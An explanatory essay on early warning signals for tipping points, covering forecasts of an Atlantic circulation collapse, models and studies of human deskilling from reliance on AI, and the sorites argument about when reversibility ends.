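Studies of collapsed systems estimate P(S | C), the chance of a signal given a collapse. A lake manager needs P(C | S), the chance of a collapse given a signal, and calculating it also requires knowing how common collapse is and how often the alarm goes off in safe lakes. The alarm in the example is still informative, since it raises the chance of collapse from 5% to 17%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3%. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% for half the alarms to be correct.

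Analysts can avoid some false alarms by first subtracting the trend from the data. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) generated data with two kinds of noise from twelve simple growth and decay curves, none of which can tip. In 11 of the combinations of curve and noise, the standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose clearly. These signals disappeared once Jäger and Füllsack subtracted the trend. They also found that the apparent warning in the global surface temperature record came entirely from the trend. Subtracting a trend won't remove false alarms caused by chance fluctuations or changes in the weather.

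### Dating an Atlantic collapse

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a collapse from warning signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. Because instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the surface temperature of part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength. The paper subtracts twice the rise in the world's average sea surface temperature to remove the effect of global warming.

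The variance and autocorrelation of this record rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then fitted the equation for a fold, assuming that the driver moves towards the tipping point at a constant speed, and calculated when the driver would reach it. Their best estimate was 2057, if emissions continue on their present course.

They recognized that the method leaves little time for detection. With the values they estimated for the Atlantic, a 50-year record would first reveal a rise in variance about 47 years before the tipping point. From about 16 years before that point, random fluctuations would tip the circulation in less than 50 years on average, too soon to complete another measurement. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation requires an even longer record.

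The range around 2057 has also changed. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 2034 to 2128. The published paper gave 2025 to 2095, according to a research summary that an AI system wrote for *InternAgent-1.5* (2026). The central date stayed the same, but the upper limit moved 33 years earlier.

Ben-Yami and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2024 paper, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. Lohmann, who works at the same institute as Peter Ditlevsen, makes the related criticism that the published interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the fitted equation is right. It leaves out the chance that the circulation has no simple fold, that the driver won't change at a constant rate, or that the equation doesn't yet apply because the system is still far from tipping.

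Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, explain why a trend that fits past data well may not predict a transition. A trend in stability can match the record closely for a long time and then stop, for example because the driver reverses. It can also change abruptly if the system depends on another system that tips first. Warning of the later collapse may then come only while the earlier one is under way, which leaves much less time than the slow change in the original driver would suggest.

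It is also unclear whether sea surface temperature is the right thing to measure. Lohmann notes that in several climate models, even the volume of water the circulation carries shows no warning signal before the circulation collapses. Studies of one simulated collapse found that variability fell in about as many regions and variables as it rose in, so a researcher who searches enough of them will find a signal somewhere.

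Knowledge of a system's physics could narrow the search for useful warning signals. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water to a detailed climate model until the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsed. They found that the fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real AMOC is heading the same way. The classical indicators gave different results when applied to different parts of the simulation. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) ran a later simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a slower northward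 drift since 1993.

Lohmann thinks this route leads to a catch-22. Warning signals appealed to researchers because they seemed to work without a realistic model, but researchers need such a model to show that a particular signal comes from slowing down and to learn what kind of change it precedes. The physical signals avoid part of this problem because their dependence on a model is explicit from the start.

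Comparing observations with models hasn't settled the dispute. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that the signals in both now agree. But the *InternAgent-1.5* summary describes research of this kind in which the models produced the observed signals only with warming far beyond the Paris climate agreement's targets. Either the models are too stable, or the signals mean something different in the real ocean. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the latest generation of models considered by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows an abrupt collapse this century. The IPCC is nonetheless less confident in that result than it was in earlier assessments.

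According to *Key drivers of large scale changes*, it takes 29 to 67 years of direct measurements, lasting until some time between 2033 and 2071, to detect even a decline in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation with 90% confidence. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

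The tipping point and the collapse may also be far apart in time. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites simulations in which up to 1,300 years passed between the two, and it reports low confidence in any timing. Even if the calculation behind 2057 were correct, it would date the tipping point, not the point of no return.

The evidence is consistent with the circulation losing stability, but it isn't enough to estimate when the circulation might tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's work on hidden signals implies that the circulation could be closer to tipping than the record suggests.

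### Better tests and cheap responses

One reply from those who still see promise in warning signals is to fit two explicit models to the data, one stable and one approaching a fold, and test which explains the record better. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends simulating 500 records from each fitted model to estimate how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a real change. By this measure, common indicators had severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. When Boettiger and Hastings applied a model-based test to their 266 chance collapses, it classified none of them as approaching a fold. They caution that the method is still vulnerable to the prosecutor's fallacy. It also shares the weakness that Lohmann identified in the Atlantic forecast, because it can compare only the models that someone has thought to fit.

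Another response is to use more of the available data. Lohmann points out that measuring many places at once can partly make up for a short record at each one, provided the places are fairly independent. Combining several time series can also help, but in the nine lakes it raised the expanding-window method's success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

The standard warning indicators can perform poorly, and machine learning might find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead in 50,000 simulated collapses of the Atlantic circulation. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tests a newer method on a simple Atlantic model and reports that the classical indicators tended to flag safe runs when the danger came from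 how fast the driver changed.

Machine-learning methods have also produced forecasts. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, place a possible collapse between 2040 and 2065, and *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) finds a steady trend towards a critical threshold. These results agree with the 2023 estimate, but they support it less than they might seem to, because nobody can check any of these methods against a real case. There is only one Atlantic circulation, and it hasn't collapsed since measurements began. EWSNet's poor results on lakes show that a model trained on simulations can perform poorly on real data.

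A warning signal can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that responding to it takes little money or effort. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a beekeeper could benefit from an unreliable alert a month in advance if it prompted preventive treatment. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that the version of EWSNet that nearly always predicted a transition could make sense where missing a collapse is worse than intervening unnecessarily.

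In the earlier example, the chance of danger is 17% after an alarm and 1.3% without one. Suppose that a colony is worth €200 and that treatment always saves it. After an alarm, the expected loss without treatment is about €35, so treatment is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Without an alarm, the expected loss is about €2.60, so if treatment costs less than that, the beekeeper should treat every colony. The alarm therefore affects the decision only when treatment costs between €2.60 and €35. A less accurate alarm narrows this range. If the alarm sounds equally often for doomed and healthy colonies (an area under the ROC curve of 0.5), the range disappears, and the beekeeper should decide from the price of treatment and the usual rate of collapse.

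## Measuring whether reliance on AI can still be reversed

Researchers can compare beehives that collapsed with ones that survived, but they can't make the same comparison for societies that depend on AI, because no society has yet handed over most of its work to AI and then tried to take it back. Some researchers have instead written equations for how skill and delegation affect each other. Others take AI away from people and measure how well they do without it.

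### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population with two numbers. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery), and D is delegation, the share of tasks people hand to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D.

The first part represents learning, which comes only from the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D. People learn faster when they already know something and more slowly as they near mastery. The small number ε represents the ability to relearn a skill from nothing, for example through schools. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

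Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = D × (1 − D) × [γ × (K − H) + δ × D],

where K is the capability of the AI on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when they see others delegating.

When K is below 1, the population has two stable states: full skill with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) and no skill with full delegation (H = 0, D = 1). An unstable state lies between them, like a hilltop between two valleys. When K rises to 1, the unstable state meets the full-skill state, which then loses its stability, leaving full delegation as the only stable state.

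Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose skill and delegation also varied at random, with the AI breaking down in 5% of time steps. Each run lasted 200 steps:

| AI capability, K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill fell most steeply at about K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. The paper's title comes from an older finding in ecology that giving prey more food can destabilise the balance between prey and predators. In the paper, a better AI similarly destabilises the balance between people and machines.

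They also tested a remedy at K = 0.9, which was to make people do a fixed share of tasks without AI:

| Tasks done without AI | Remaining skill |
|---|---|
| no requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In Park and colleagues' simulation, a 20% rule, or one AI-free day in a working week, leaves people with 92% more skill than no rule. But their skill still falls from about 0.8 to 0.305, less than two-fifths of its starting level, so Park and colleagues are wrong to say that the rule preserves most of human capability.

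### What the threshold rests on

Park and colleagues placed real AI systems on this scale by dividing each system's test score by an expert's score and averaging the result over four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Park and colleagues treat these values as upper limits because a system can do better on tests than at work.

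If the threshold is taken literally, we crossed it more than three years ago. Whether a collapse should be visible by now depends on how long one simulated step lasts, which is undefined in the model. If a step is a week, about 195 of the 200 steps passed between March 2023 and December 2026, and skill should already have collapsed. If a step is a month, only 45 steps passed in that time, and more than three-quarters of the simulation is still to come.

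There is little evidence for the equations. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β separately for students, doctors, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots, each from a single figure for skill loss. They acknowledge that one unknown can always be made to fit one figure. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school tests, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. Their three-parameter model did well against rivals with 16 or 30. But the average OECD score fell only from 500 to 472 between 2003 and 2022, and such a gradual decline can't show whether an abrupt drop lies ahead. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the two stable states.

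The value of 0.85 also depends on where the simulations start. With their standard settings, γ and δ are equal, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. The simulated people begin with a skill of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so they start delegating more at any K above 0.7. When the equations are solved without randomness, this population becomes fully dependent even at K = 0.8. The simulations don't match the printed equations exactly, because they also limit the range of tasks that AI can do. A population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates only 2% keeps its skill at K = 0.9. In this model, then, judging whether it is too late requires knowing how skilled people still are and how much they already delegate, as well as how capable the AI is.

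### How long relearning would take

Park and colleagues expect dependence on AI to be practically irreversible. They say a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover, but their own equation gives a much shorter time.

Suppose people have lost all their skill and then stop delegating completely. With D = 0, the skill equation becomes dH/dt = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H), and the time needed to reach skill H is

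t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε × (1 − H))] / [α × (1 + ε)].

With the paper's values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people reach a skill of 0.5 after ln(102) / 0.0505, or about 92 steps. The paper gives about 2,000 steps, which is 1/(α × ε). That is how long it would take to go from 0 to 1 if people never learned any faster than they did at the very beginning. But they do learn faster, because every bit of skill makes the next bit easier to acquire. Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε itself:

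| Ability to relearn, ε | Steps to reach a skill of 0.5 | 1/(α × ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 184 | 200,000 |

Each tenfold cut in ε adds only about 46 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report recovery times of 77.8 steps for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. The formula gives nearly the same values (77.7 and 27.9) for people who start with a skill of 0.01, so their calculations seem to be right and the figure of 2,000 seems to be wrong.

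Recovery can be faster than the loss. Under full delegation, skill takes about 130 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and without delegation it takes 78 steps to climb back. If the fall took a decade, the recovery would take about six years. Recovery would take centuries only if people learned far more slowly than they forgot, but in the model's fit to the school scores, they learn about three times as fast as they forget.

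Skill recovers less if people can't stop delegating. With delegation held at 25%, it recovers to about 0.80, and at 50% it recovers to 0.41. At 80% it never gets above 0.01. People in the model also don't cut back on their own. At K = 0.9, K + D is greater than 1 once they delegate more than a tenth of their tasks, and delegation then keeps growing even if everyone has perfect skill.

In this model, therefore, loss of skill is close to permanent mainly when nobody can cut delegation, so the point of no return depends on the means available for cutting it. A firm that would lose its customers by using less AI might pass that point while its staff are still excellent, but a government that could make every firm cut back at once might still be able to reverse the loss long after most of the skill had gone.

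### Watching for critical slowing down

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for critical slowing down as a warning of the threshold. Their equations give little reason to expect a good warning. Near the state of full skill, a small disturbance in skill dies away at a rate of α × (1 + ε), which does not depend on the AI at all. A disturbance in delegation dies away at a rate of γ × (1 − K), which falls to zero as K approaches 1:

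| AI capability, K | Steps to undo half a disturbance in delegation | Steps to undo half a disturbance in skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| 0.85 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 27.7 | 13.7 |
| 1 | never | 13.7 |

Only fluctuations in delegation slow down, so testing skill would be the wrong way to detect the slowdown. Changes in delegation do affect skill, but their effects would be hard to separate from skill's own fluctuations, which are slower than those in delegation until K reaches about 0.9, when the simulated population has already collapsed.

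Park and colleagues attribute the collapse at 0.85 to random fluctuations that push people over the ridge between the two stable states before the bifurcation at K = 1. If they are right, this is noise-induced tipping, which usually gives little warning. If the simulated people instead started on the wrong side of the ridge, they never approached a tipping point, so slowing down could not have appeared. In either case, a monitor would learn little from skill scores. It would be better to track delegation, and its level would be more useful than its fluctuations.

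### Taking the AI away from doctors

A more direct method is to remove the AI and see what people can do. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

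In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after they had got used to it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several weaknesses that critics have found in the study. The patients differed between the two periods, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues add that the number of examinations nearly doubled, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Perhaps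 the most serious problem is that even in the examinations that used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI arrived. This suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed too.

A more basic limit is that the study could not show whether the doctors would have recovered without the AI, because the AI stayed in use on other days and the data end after three months.

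Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, added the missing stage. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

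| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.76 to 1.12 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval). In the Polish study, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 0.69, which is below that range. The two studies used different measures, but a loss as large as the Polish one would probably have shown up.

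Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. That is plausible, but their data can't show whether the doctors' skill recovered or was never lost. They averaged over the whole final stage, so a dip in the first few weeks could be hidden. The AI also gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage, and all of them had up to two years of extra practice by then.

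Other evidence from medicine is scarce. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors who worked partly with AI maintained their detection rates when working without it, though they too were gaining experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

### Students and online volunteers

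Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Park and colleagues, after four 90-minute sessions these students scored 17% lower than others in later exams without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop.

Park and colleagues cite the students who got hints as early support for their claim about recovery, saying that those who kept practising "recovered fully". But they also report that those students had not declined. The experiment is evidence that practice protects skill, but it does not show whether students who had relied on the answers could have caught up later.

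Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within 15 minutes. They gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The rule for excluding weak participants was less strict for the AI group, which may have exaggerated the gap. In the second experiment, which had 585 participants and a fairer rule, the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%.

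How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use it, so the gap may be partly due to existing differences between the two groups.

A drop after 15 minutes is unlikely to be the slow forgetting in Park and colleagues' equations. The group without AI had just solved 11 problems, while many of the AI users had solved few or none themselves, so they had missed some practice. They may also have lost patience when the easy answers stopped. An hour of practice might have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues mention one study, by Barcaui, that found lasting effects in undergraduates after coursework with AI.

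To test whether a loss of skill is reversible, researchers would have to keep people off AI for weeks or months and measure their skill repeatedly. They would also need a similar group that never used AI, to show how much people improve through practice alone, and another that kept using it. It would be a sign of a threshold if skill returned after six months of reliance but not after three years, but not if it returned along the same kind of curve after short and long periods of reliance.

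### Outages and drills

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, creating an unplanned experiment in losing access to AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to study programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Later accounts of research on the ban emphasize different results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, but says developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

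The ban did no obvious lasting damage to programmers' work, but ChatGPT was less than six months old, and few people could have forgotten how to program in that time. The result shows that reliance was reversible in 2023, but it is weak evidence about people who have worked with much better tools for years.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, who gave up AI chatbots for four working days and kept diaries. They put tasks off until the study ended, dropped some and settled for lower quality in others. Several had underestimated how long their work would take. One participant, who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, said she would not have taken part if one had been due that week.

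Her remark points to a problem with voluntary drills. People schedule them for quiet weeks, and those who depend on AI most stay away, so the results look better than they would in a real outage. Oh and colleagues also warn against reading the disruption as lost skill. Much of it arose because people had organised their work around instant help, and some found that colleagues could help them better than the AI had. An organisation might cope badly on the first day without AI but quite well by the tenth, or it might get through one day by postponing everything difficult. A short drill therefore shows whether people can get through an outage, but not whether they could give up AI permanently.

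Aviation has more experience with this. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Park and colleagues report that pilots who had long relied on automation kept most of their manual dexterity, but 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing). A drill that tested only hand-flying would have missed the weaker skill. The equations would also miss it because they use a single H for all skills.

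Drills also produce information slowly. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 examinations without AI before the change and 820 after it. At 20 examinations per AI-free day, each set would take almost three and a half years with one such day a month, or about nine months with one a week. Weekly AI-free days would also help the doctors keep their skill. Random breakdowns of the AI have the same benefit in Park and colleagues' simulations. At K = 0.9, people keep a skill of 0.346 if the AI fails a quarter of the time, but only 0.127 if it never fails. A perfectly reliable AI would therefore harm skill the most, and it would also leave observers with no outages to learn from.

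### The "reversibility threshold"

Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a "reversibility threshold" past which institutions could not justify rebuilding human expertise. The threshold concerns their capacity to question and change what an AI recommends, which is harder to measure than the number of polyps a clinic finds. In the standard version of the paper's model, an institution that delegates everything loses 8% of this capacity each year, and another 9% if it leaves the capacity unused.

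Sahoo's model can't show whether a loss is reversible, because nothing in its equation restores capacity. In the model, an institution that keeps delegating even a small fixed share of its decisions will eventually fall below any threshold, however low. Sahoo treats the threshold's appearance at slow, medium and fast rates of loss as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation guarantees that the threshold will appear at all three rates.

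The paper also doesn't give the amount of capacity left at the threshold. It gives only the time taken to reach it, which is 15 to 20 years at the standard rates, 8 to 12 at the fast rates and 40 to 50 at the slow rates. An institution that delegated everything from the start and never used its own capacity would have 2% to 6% left after 15 to 20 years at the standard rates, and 8% to 13% left after 40 to 50 years at the slow rates. These ranges don't overlap, so under that assumption no single threshold could produce both sets of times.

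Sahoo lists five things that people could measure, but gives no data for them:

- how much longer people take to decide than the AI takes to make a recommendation
- how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention
- whether institutions can coordinate without AI
- how often people challenge the AI's recommendations
- whether policy drifts towards goals that nobody endorsed

All of these measures are hard to interpret. For example, people might challenge an AI less often because they have lost the ability to judge it, or because it now makes fewer mistakes.

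The only test against real data uses the US federal budget. According to Sahoo, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. (The paper also says that prevention made up about 86% of federal spending before the crisis, which can't be right because the budget was in the trillions.) The decline might show that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but it measures money rather than ability, and most of the period came before governments could delegate much to AI. Sahoo also doesn't estimate how much it would cost to rebuild a particular kind of expertise, how long that would take or how much the institution would be willing to pay, all of which are needed to locate the threshold.

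### Why whole societies are harder to measure

The world has only one economy, so there is no control group for studying its adoption of AI. Countries that adopt AI at different speeds could serve as a partial substitute, as in the comparison of school scores, but they differ in wealth, schooling and politics. They also compete with one another, so a country that holds back from AI is still affected by other countries' choices.

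Records of reliance on AI are short, and AI capability, which drives that reliance, is changing fast. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, over which the share who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. Three measurements can show a trend, but they are far too few to calculate a meaningful variance or autocorrelation. On Park and colleagues' scale, AI capability rose from 0.57 to 0.86 in a single generation of models. A system pushed that quickly may cross a threshold before its fluctuations have time to change.

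Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of a fishing community that slowly turns to other work. Surveys can record when people stop fishing, but it is much harder to tell when they stop thinking of themselves as a fishing community, and there is little regular data on that. Autocorrelation can also mislead. Social media posts become more alike as a holiday approaches, even though no tipping point is near. Autocorrelation has worked better for food crises, where a satellite measures soil moisture every 3.5 days and less frequent data gave poorer warnings. There is no comparable source of frequent data on human influence over society.

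False alarms also do political harm. Global Tipping Points says that failed predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and of peak oil around 2000 made the public suspicious of later warnings. Wrongly announcing the point of no return for AI could make the next warning easier to ignore.

With gradual disempowerment, the people watching for a loss of control may be losing their own skills too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, worry that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. They call for a formal definition of disempowerment and for studies that follow it over time. One of their examples is an AI that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an epidemic. If everyone comes to depend on it, there may be too few human experts left to notice when it is wrong.

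People already misjudge how much skill they have left. In an experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared how fast people solved logic puzzles while AI was available with how fast they solved them afterwards. Those who had used the AI gave an average of 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute afterwards, while those who hadn't gave 0.15 more. A manager who judged staff by their daily output would therefore overrate those who relied on AI. In the three-wave survey, only 59.1% of respondents were confident that they could check the AI's work on complex problems, though confidence is a poor measure of ability.

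An organisation is better off writing its tests and setting the pass mark before it hands work over to AI, while it still employs people who know what good work looks like. If it waits until it suspects a problem, those people may have left, and it may have to rely on the AI to write the tests.

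## The sorites argument that no single step ends reversibility

If an organisation sets a pass mark before it hands work over to AI, someone will ask why one point less should count as failure. If a health service could still do without AI when it has 100 capable radiologists, it could surely do so with 99. The sorites argument repeats this reasoning until it seems to prove that nothing ever becomes irreversible. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

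### The argument and its mirror image

Take the hypothetical health service whose 400 radiologists retire one by one while AI reads the X-rays. "Going back" means training a new generation to work without the AI. The argument has two premises:

1. With 400 capable radiologists left, going back is feasible.
2. If going back is feasible with some number of radiologists, it is also feasible with one fewer.

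Applying the second premise 400 times leads to the conclusion that going back is feasible with no radiologists at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), such an argument needs a series of cases that differ only slightly from their neighbours, and a word that applies to the first case but not the last. "Feasible" meets these conditions here. Philosophers call a word tolerant if a tiny difference never affects whether it applies, so the second premise can be called the tolerance premise.

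The mirror version of the argument starts with nobody left who can read an X-ray, when the service can't go back by itself. Adding one radiologist wouldn't change that, nor would adding another, so going back is infeasible even with 400. This version needs no new assumption about small steps, because "if feasible with 100, then feasible with 99" is logically equivalent to "if infeasible with 99, then infeasible with 100". The tolerance premise therefore implies that going back is always feasible if the argument starts with 400 radiologists, and never feasible if it starts with none.

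People who don't want to act could use either conclusion, with an official citing the first to delay a decision for another year or a fatalist citing the second to justify not deciding at all. Writing about AI sometimes switches between the two. According to Jedlička, Krook (2025) expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy that reaches a tipping point when people lose control of society. If the decline is irrevocable from the start, the point of no return is also at the start, and the tipping point only marks when the damage is complete.

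Since going back is feasible with 400 radiologists and infeasible with none, ordinary logic requires the tolerance premise to be false somewhere. There must be some number of radiologists with whom going back is feasible, but would not be with one fewer. Many people find that incredible. They conclude either that there is no such number, and so no point of no return to find, or that there is one but nobody can know it. A monitoring programme would fail in both cases.

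A sorites argument doesn't assume that any step causes the next, though it is easy to confuse with a slippery-slope argument. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that respectable slippery-slope arguments depend on evidence about what one step is likely to cause. Hendrycks and colleagues make this kind of argument when they describe control being lost through small, sensible decisions, because they expect each handover to make the next one harder to refuse. Evidence about how firms compete could refute their account but wouldn't affect the sorites argument.

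### Three tests of the tolerance premise

The example of the aeroplane with ten hours of fuel refutes the premise. After 266 minutes it has 334 minutes of fuel left and needs 332.5 to get home. After 267 minutes it has 333 and needs 333.75, so it can no longer get home. Every minute of the flight reduces the spare fuel by the same 2.25 minutes, and the 267th matters only because less than that was left when it began. A small change in a quantity can therefore change the answer to a yes-or-no question about it.

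Premise 2 is also false for a system with a fold bifurcation. In the equation for the ball and the valley, suppose the driver r falls from 0 in steps of 0.001, the ball settles after each step, and the actor can halt the driver but never raise it. The upper valley still exists after step 384 but has disappeared after step 385, so step 384 is the last at which stopping would save the system. An observer would see nothing unusual at step 385, which starts the ball moving at a speed of 0.001, just as every earlier step did. The ball soon comes to rest after the earlier steps, but after step 385 it keeps moving, and the fall takes more than 200 time units.

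These two cases help explain why the premise is so persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* mentions the suggestion that people hear such premises as rules of thumb, like "people have ten toes", which is acceptable even though a few people have eleven. "One more minute won't make the difference" is an excellent rule of thumb on a long flight because it is wrong only once, but the sorites argument requires a rule with no exceptions.

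The radiologists are a harder case. Suppose each one who is left can train two people every five years, and that the number of teachers stays constant while the training goes on. If R radiologists are left, a new generation of 400 takes 1,000/R years:

| Radiologists left | Years since the retirements began | Years to train a new generation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 125 | 13.75 | 8 |
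| 100 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 19.95 | 1,000 |

When the number falls from 100 to 99, training takes about five weeks longer, but no fuel runs out and no valley disappears. Five years of training is feasible by any ordinary standard and a thousand years isn't. The table doesn't show where between them training stops being feasible, because that depends on how long patients would put up with a depleted service and how much taxpayers would spend. People have no exact limit in mind for either, so the vagueness here is real, and philosophers have developed theories of vagueness for cases like this.

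### Is there a last feasible case?

In *Vagueness*, Williamson (1994) defends the view that ordinary logic is right and the boundary exists. On this view, one particular grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, although nobody can know which. If he is right, the service might feasibly be able to go back with 91 radiologists but not with 90. Williamson thinks the way people use a word fixes its boundaries, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Slightly different habits of speech would have put the boundary somewhere else.

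He explains the ignorance with a margin-for-error principle. If somebody knows that going back is feasible with a given number of radiologists, it must also be feasible with one fewer, because otherwise they would be right only by luck. If the minimum were 91, going back would be feasible with 91 radiologists, but nobody could know that it was.

The principle resembles the tolerance premise, but *Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Raffman and Hyde, 2025) records Williamson's claim that it creates no paradox. If somebody knows that going back is feasible with 92, it follows that it is feasible with 91. To get to 90, they would have to know that it is feasible with 91, and the principle doesn't provide that knowledge, so the chain stops at 91.

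A margin for error matters even when the threshold does not depend on the meaning of a word. If a fuel gauge may overstate the remaining fuel by nine minutes' worth, the pilot can be sure of getting home only until about 263 minutes into the flight, four minutes before the true limit. A better gauge would shrink that gap, but no instrument would show that 91 was the boundary of "feasible".

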